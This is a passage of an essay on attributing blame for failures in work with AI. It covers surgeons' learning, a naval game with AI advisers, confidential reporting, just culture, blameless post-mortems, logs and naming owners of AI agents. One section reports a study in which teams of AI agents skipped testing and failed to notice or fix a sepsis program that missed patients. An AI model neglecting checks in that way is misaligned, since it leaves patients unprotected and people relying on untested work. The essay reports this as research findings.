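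The evidence that surgeons learn from colleagues' failures is weaker than the evidence about their own failures. The estimated effect of colleagues' failures is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and it shrinks when the researchers let the effect of a surgeon's own failures vary with the surgeon's experience. This is unfortunate for anyone who runs a reporting system, since such systems are meant to help people learn from others' failures.

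Surgeons with more earlier successes seemed to learn better from their own failures. In the model that includes this effect, the coefficient for one more failure is 0.521 − 0.00189 × the surgeon's earlier successes, which reaches zero at about 276 successes. The surgeons averaged only 92 operations each in the data, so fewer than a third can have reached that number. KC and colleagues suggest that success might help because a successful surgeon feels less threatened by a failure and knows more about where to look for its cause. The first reason is consistent with Campbell and Sedikides' finding that threat increases the self-serving bias.

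### When responsibility is unclear

Myers, Staats and Gino (2014), in *'My Bad!'*, used field and laboratory data to study attribution directly. They predicted that people who are unsure who was responsible for a failure are less likely to attribute it to themselves, and so put less effort into learning from it. Their results supported this prediction.

Users often can't tell whether they or the AI made an error, and the theory of Myers and colleagues predicts that such users will make less effort to improve. But taking responsibility helps only people who contributed to the failure. A subpostmaster who blamed a shortfall on their own bookkeeping could have spent years checking the books without finding the fault in Horizon.

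Both papers need independent confirmation, partly because Francesca Gino co-wrote them. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 after an internal investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four studies, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino denies misconduct. GBH News does not name the four studies, so its report is not evidence against these two papers specifically. Many Co-Authors, an online project, has asked all 143 of Gino's co-authors where the data for their joint articles came from, but it publishes their answers without vetting them.

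An experiment by Bazarova and Hancock provides better evidence that how people explain a failure affects their later performance. They had groups of three make decisions together by computer and told every group that it had failed, regardless of how well it had done. They then led members to blame themselves, each other, the group as a whole or the circumstances. The explanation affected how the groups worked together and how well they did on the next task. But because the failures were fake, no explanation was more accurate than another, so the experiment can't show that correct attributions help people more than comforting ones.

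People can also fail to learn for reasons that have little to do with blame. Some may stop paying attention once they hear that they have failed. *Failure to Learn From Failure Is Mitigated* (Keith, Horvath and colleagues, 2021) examined this problem in two preregistered experiments, and its title indicates that the problem can be reduced. An employee who repeats a mistake is therefore not necessarily blaming somebody else.

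### Commanders with two AI advisers

People who work with several AI systems also have to decide which one to blame. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) had 26 people each play six rounds of a naval battle game. The player commanded five aircraft and had two AI advisers. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, one adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's ship, and the other recommended how many should attack the enemy's. The player then had 30 seconds to decide.

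The timing of the defence mattered most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. Parakh and Feigh report that after a bad game, many players kept the same defensive strategy and delayed their attack instead. The researchers conclude that these players blamed the wrong decision, and in effect the wrong adviser.

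The statistical test behind this conclusion seems to measure something else. Its published coefficients and standard errors match the counts below, which cover 27 pairs of consecutive games in which the player kept the same overall strategy. These appear to include pairs in which the player also kept the same attack timing.

| Attack in the earlier game | That game went badly | That game went well |
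|---|---|---|
| Early | 11 | 4 |
| Late | 2 | 10 |

If so, the significant result (p = 0.002) means that late attacks tended to occur in good games, not that players changed their timing more often after bad ones. Players did well in 10 of the 12 games with a late attack but only 4 of the 15 with an early one. A player who delayed the attack after a bad game may therefore have drawn a sensible lesson. Some games were also much harder than others, which could explain the difference instead.

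Other results are more consistent with the researchers' conclusion. Players tended to become more cautious after heavy losses than after big wins (p = 0.043), although late and gradual defence was one of the bolder strategies. With a looser definition of winning and losing, the difference was not significant (p = 0.135). The game also made it hard to assign credit and blame accurately. Players had poorly trained advisers in the easiest games and fully trained ones in the rest, so they could win with bad advice or lose with good advice.

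The experiment suggests that people sometimes respond to a failure by changing something other than its main cause. But it had 26 players, too few to estimate reliably how often people do this, and it doesn't show that they would do it at work. Parakh and Feigh also inferred whom players blamed from what the players did next. After each game, they had asked players whether either adviser had given a bad suggestion, but they did not analyse the answers. Those answers could show whether players who delayed their attack blamed the attack adviser.

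### Fixing the wrong part of the system

Misplaced blame can lead an organization to waste money retraining the people who use an AI system when the system is at fault, or replacing the system when the problem is how people review its work.

An invented example shows the harm these mistakes might do. At each of two accounting firms, an AI system makes serious errors in 50 of 1,000 memos. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors, and the 20 they miss cause 20 clients to file late. At firm A, 40 of the 50 errors come from an out-of-date tax calendar in the AI system. At firm B, the errors have no common source, but reviewers have only four minutes to check each memo.

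| | What the managers do | AI errors | Share caught | Late filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Retrain the reviewers | 50 | 70% | 15 |
| Firm A | Update the tax calendar | 10 | 60% | 4 |
| Firm B | Buy an AI that makes 20% fewer errors | 40 | 60% | 16 |
| Firm B | Give reviewers ten minutes per memo | 50 | 90% | 5 |

Both firms improve a little even when they fix the wrong thing, which may convince their managers that they have found the cause. But Firm B could end up worse off. If its reviewers trust the new AI more and catch only 45% of the AI's errors, 22 clients will file late.

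Which mistake an organization makes may depend on who explains the failures, since users and AI vendors have opposite reasons to shift blame.

To avoid these mistakes, the firms' managers need to know which change would prevent the most late filings, and they can test that without settling who deserves the blame. Firm B could give reviewers ten minutes for each memo in a randomly chosen half and compare how many errors they catch in each half. Firm A could sort the errors by type and see that most involve the same calendar. Neither test would work if the incident reports listed only "user error".

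### Confidential reporting

The best-known system for collecting reports from people who might otherwise keep quiet is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe mistakes and hazards, and NASA removes their names before it shares the reports. NASA is not the regulator and can't punish anyone. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator, though not for a crime or an accident.

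People seem to need encouragement to report failures. In *Hidden failures*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2020) report five studies with 1,238 people, who shared their failures less readily than their successes even though the failures contained more useful information. If people hold back even in a study, employees whose jobs depend on their record probably hold back more. Organizations may lose useful lessons as a result, since the failures that the surgeons may have learned from were their colleagues'.

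It is hard to show how much safer confidential reporting has made flying. Engines, training and collision warnings all improved over the same decades, and a rise in reports can mean more mistakes or more willingness to report them. Confidentiality also doesn't make reports accurate, because a pilot who wrongly believes the autopilot was at fault will blame it in a confidential report too.

Waiving penalties may also prompt fewer reports from office workers than from pilots. A pilot who might lose a licence has a strong reason to report in exchange for a waiver. An employee who hides AI use often fears losing credit with colleagues, which no regulator can prevent. Removing names from reports would help such employees more, but in a team of five, everyone may be able to guess who wrote one.

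### Just culture

A just culture is an organization's policy of punishing recklessness and deliberate harm but not honest mistakes. Many airlines and hospitals have adopted versions of it, and European law requires it for reporting aviation safety incidents. Some versions add a middle category for people who take a risk they wrongly believe is small or justified. Managers are supposed to coach these people and find out why the risk seemed reasonable.

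To tell the categories apart, managers often use a substitution test, which asks whether another person with the same training, information and workload might well have done the same thing. In the memo case, it could work like this:

- A reviewer who had four minutes per memo checked the figures but missed the date. Most colleagues would have missed it too, so the firm should change the workload and not punish the reviewer.
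- A reviewer had enough time but skipped the dates because the AI had got the last 200 right. Many colleagues would have drifted into the same habit. The firm should coach the reviewer and look for ways to keep reviewers alert.
- A reviewer saw a warning that the AI's tax calendar was out of date and signed the memo unread. Few colleagues would have done that, so a penalty may be fair.

The test focuses on what the person knew and could do, the facts that separate a careless operator from a moral crumple zone. People can still reach different answers depending on how they describe what the operator did. In the Uber case, a judge who asks whether other operators would have stopped watching an uneventful road will probably say yes, because automation complacency is so common, while one who asks whether they would have looked at a phone may say no.

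Whoever applies the test also knows the outcome, and a missed date looks more careless once the client has paid a penalty. A firm could reduce this problem by giving the same memo to several other reviewers, with the usual time limit and without telling them that it contains an error. If most of them miss the error too, the firm has evidence that a typical reviewer would have missed it.

Senior managers usually decide whether a mistake was honest or reckless, and they may judge this poorly. An Economist column about blame at work describes research in which people with more power were more punitive. It also describes a 2009 paper in which volunteers read about a politician's failure and then wrote about one of their own. Those who read that the politician blamed special interests were more likely to blame others for their own failure than those who read that he or she accepted responsibility.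 Reading about a politician is very different from working for a manager who blames people, but the result suggests that a no-blame policy will achieve little if the managers who announce it keep blaming their staff.

### Post-mortems without personal blame

Google, Etsy and other software companies popularized the blameless post-mortem. After an outage, engineers write down what happened and when, what each person knew at the time, which conditions contributed and what the company will change. They assume that everyone acted reasonably on the information they had. In a blameless post-mortem of the deletion of PocketOS's database, engineers would still record that the company had left a token in a file, but they would also ask why nobody had realized that the token could delete data.

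Engineers like blameless post-mortems because colleagues who don't expect blame have less reason to leave things out. The evidence that these post-mortems prevent later failures is mostly indirect. Companies that write good post-mortems probably also have good engineers and tools, so we can't tell from their record how much the post-mortems contributed. Bazarova and Hancock's experiment supports the assumption that how a group explains a failure affects what it does next, but not the claim that leaving out personal blame works best.

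Myers and colleagues' results suggest that people may learn more when they know they were responsible. If so, a post-mortem that attributes everything to "the process" could make individuals learn less. A company can avoid this by stating what people did without judging them morally. For example, if the post-mortem says "The engineer approved the deletion without opening the plan", the engineer can see what to do differently, and readers can ask why the tool allowed anyone to approve a plan they had not opened.

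Ren's reflection questions could also fit into such a review, although students answered them before their final answer and not after a failure.

### Independent investigators

A company that reviews its own failure may protect itself even if it does not blame its employees. Independent investigators have less reason to protect the company. Outsiders judged more fairly in Coutts and colleagues' study, which supports this, but they judged performance on a quiz, not the cause of an accident.

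AI has no real equivalent of the NTSB. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of the AI Incident Database, notes that dedicated investigating teams supply the details in aviation's records, while the database depends on companies to volunteer an official response. The study concludes that the database is currently most useful for showing which incidents happen and how the parties respond, not for teaching developers how to avoid future failures.

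Methods for finding the causes of AI incidents are also at an early stage, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. One approach it describes uses language models to read incident reports and suggest possible causes for a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back through the combinations of events that could have produced it. This could help investigators consider more possibilities, but a language model can't determine from a one-sided report what the company left out.

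No firm can afford an outside investigation of every minor error, such as a wrong date, so it has to choose which failures get one. It would be better to choose by the harm a failure could have caused than by how mysterious its cause looks, because failures with an obvious culprit often get too little attention. Vinit Desai, a management researcher, found that when an organization's failures could be traced to a few people, others took a narrower view of who was responsible, whether or not that view was accurate. He concluded that this led to less thorough investigations and fewer changes across the organization, according to Fortune (2015).

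### Logs of who did what

Much of the evidence that investigators need about work with AI has to come from logs. A useful log records the instructions, permissions and approvals that would help to settle the dispute over Kiro. It also records the version of the system, what the reviewer opened and for how long. With such a log, the accounting firm could see that its reviewer had spent 50 seconds on the memo and that the AI had taken the wrong deadline from an old calendar.

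Logs can also correct people's memories, as CoTrace did, but they are less useful for explaining why somebody did something. The reviewer may have spent fifty seconds on the memo out of laziness, or because 40 more were due that afternoon. To find out, somebody has to look at the workload and talk to the reviewer.

Parakh and Feigh recommend that systems show users how much each decision contributed to the result, but they did not test such a display. It would be harder to build than a log, because the effect of one decision depends on the others. In their game, once a player departed from the advisers' recommendations, the advisers faced a new situation and changed their recommendations. To estimate what one decision contributed, a researcher would have to replay the game many times with only that decision changed. Companies can do this with many AI systems, for instance by running an agent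 again with narrower permissions, but they can't rerun a human reviewer's work under the same conditions, such as the same level of fatigue.

Companies that want complete logs have to limit how managers may use them. Otherwise, employees may switch to private tools, a risk Ye warned about in newsrooms.

### Should one person be responsible?

Wiles and colleagues, among others, recommend naming one person responsible for each AI agent. This remedy is contested because the named person can either prevent a failure or just take the blame for it.

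The case for an owner starts with diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to do less because they expect someone else to act. Suppose a reviewer working alone checks the dates in a memo 80% of the time, while each member of a team of four checks them only 30% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that nobody on the team checks is 0.7⁴, or 24%, compared with 20% for the lone reviewer, so the team is slightly more likely to leave the dates unchecked.

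In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested ways to prevent this in teams made up entirely of AI agents. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch 95% of the cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. Meeting both targets was impossible because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The researchers measured how far each program favoured safety over savings.

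A single agent usually caught more cases than a team with a project manager and eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Srinivasan and colleagues then estimated how much different changes helped, on average across five Claude models, and how much of each gain remained after they accounted for those three behaviours:

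| Change from the ordinary team | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Gain not explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| One agent works alone | 24 | 4 |
| The team gets a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| The manager writes a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| The team gets both | 32 | 12 |

The manager made one of the coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and free to change any part of it. This helped mainly because agents tested more and fixed the problems they found. The document seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious. A lead alone gave uneven results, both in this task and in a second one, where agents built a program that recommends news articles. Combining the lead with the document was the most reliable approach.

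Two other ways of assigning responsibility did not close the gap. In one, the researchers told every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program, as in a company policy that "safety is everyone's job". In the other, coders had to report any safety concern to the manager, who decided what to do, as in many real reporting lines.

Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment tested AI agents, not people, so it doesn't show that naming a responsible employee would work. An AI agent has no career to protect and can't resent an unfair assignment. But the safety lead helped even though nobody could punish it, so the benefit must have come from a clear task and the power to carry it out, not from fear of blame. One weakness of the analysis is that the AI model that labelled the agents' behaviour already had access to each program's results. It had to quote evidence for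 each label, but it may still have been biased towards finding neglect when patients had gone untreated.

Desai's findings are the best evidence against naming an owner. If investigations become narrower when a failure points to one person, a company that names an owner in advance may make every failure point to one person. People may readily concentrate blame in this way. *Praise-Many, Blame-Fewer* (Schein, Jackson and colleagues, 2019) describes sharing praise widely in a group and blaming only a few members as a common and successful strategy. It may well keep most members content, even when the group has the wrong explanation for a failure.

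Knowing who is accountable for an AI incident does not guarantee a response. *From Incidents to Insights* found that companies and others were no more likely to respond to an incident in the AI Incident Database when there was a known accountable party, and some evidence suggested they were less likely to. This is only a correlation, and the known parties may have had better lawyers.

Much of this disagreement comes from using "responsible" for two different jobs. The safety lead in the AI teams had to find problems and could fix them. The bankers Lee and colleagues interviewed had to answer for decisions they could neither explain nor change. To check which job it has created, a company that names an owner could ask whether that person can see the logs, pause the system, change its permissions and get more time for reviewers. If the owner lacks most of these powers, the company has probably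 created a moral crumple zone.

### Does review without blame weaken accountability?

Critics of blame-free review object that people take less care if they know an honest account will protect them. They also point out that some failures deserve punishment. Subpostmasters went to prison because of Horizon's errors, and a report that lists "contributing factors" and names no one would be an inadequate response to what happened to them.

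Whether protecting people who report mistakes is worth some loss of care depends partly on how many mistakes the reports prevent. Suppose that staff at a firm that punishes mistakes make 100 a year and report 20. Staff at a firm that protects people who report are slightly less careful and make 110 mistakes, but they report 80. If every two reports let a firm prevent one mistake the following year, the firm that punishes will have 90 mistakes that year and the firm that protects will have 70. With 80 reports, the firm that protects would do worse only if its staff made more than 130 mistakes to begin with. These figures are invented, and no study of AI at work has measured the real ones. The calculation also assumes that managers act on the reports, because otherwise the firm has the extra mistakes without preventing any.

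Punishment can also interfere with the learning it is meant to encourage. KC and colleagues suggest that inquiry boards and the threat of lawsuits may give surgeons more reason to explain away a mistake than to learn from it. This is speculation, since they did not compare hospitals with stricter and milder boards, but it fits the finding that people are more self-serving when they have more at stake.

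Defenders of blame-free review reply that an organization can separate learning from sanctions by using different people, rules and evidence for each. American transport works roughly this way, because the NTSB leaves blame to courts and prosecutors. US law bars the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages but allows its investigators' factual findings. People can still be held accountable for the worst conduct, because confidential reporting in aviation does not protect crimes and a just culture does not protect recklessness.

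Separating investigation from punishment protects the investigation but doesn't make the punishment fair. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged only the operator, despite the NTSB's wider findings. The two processes also depend on each other in practice. For example, a witness who was candid with the Horizon inquiry could expect detectives to read its report.

Keeping reviews of mistakes separate from decisions about bonuses is hardest in a small firm, where the same partner may be in charge of both. Such a firm could ask someone from outside to run the review. It could also promise in writing, before anything goes wrong, not to punish anyone for a mistake they report themselves unless they acted recklessly.
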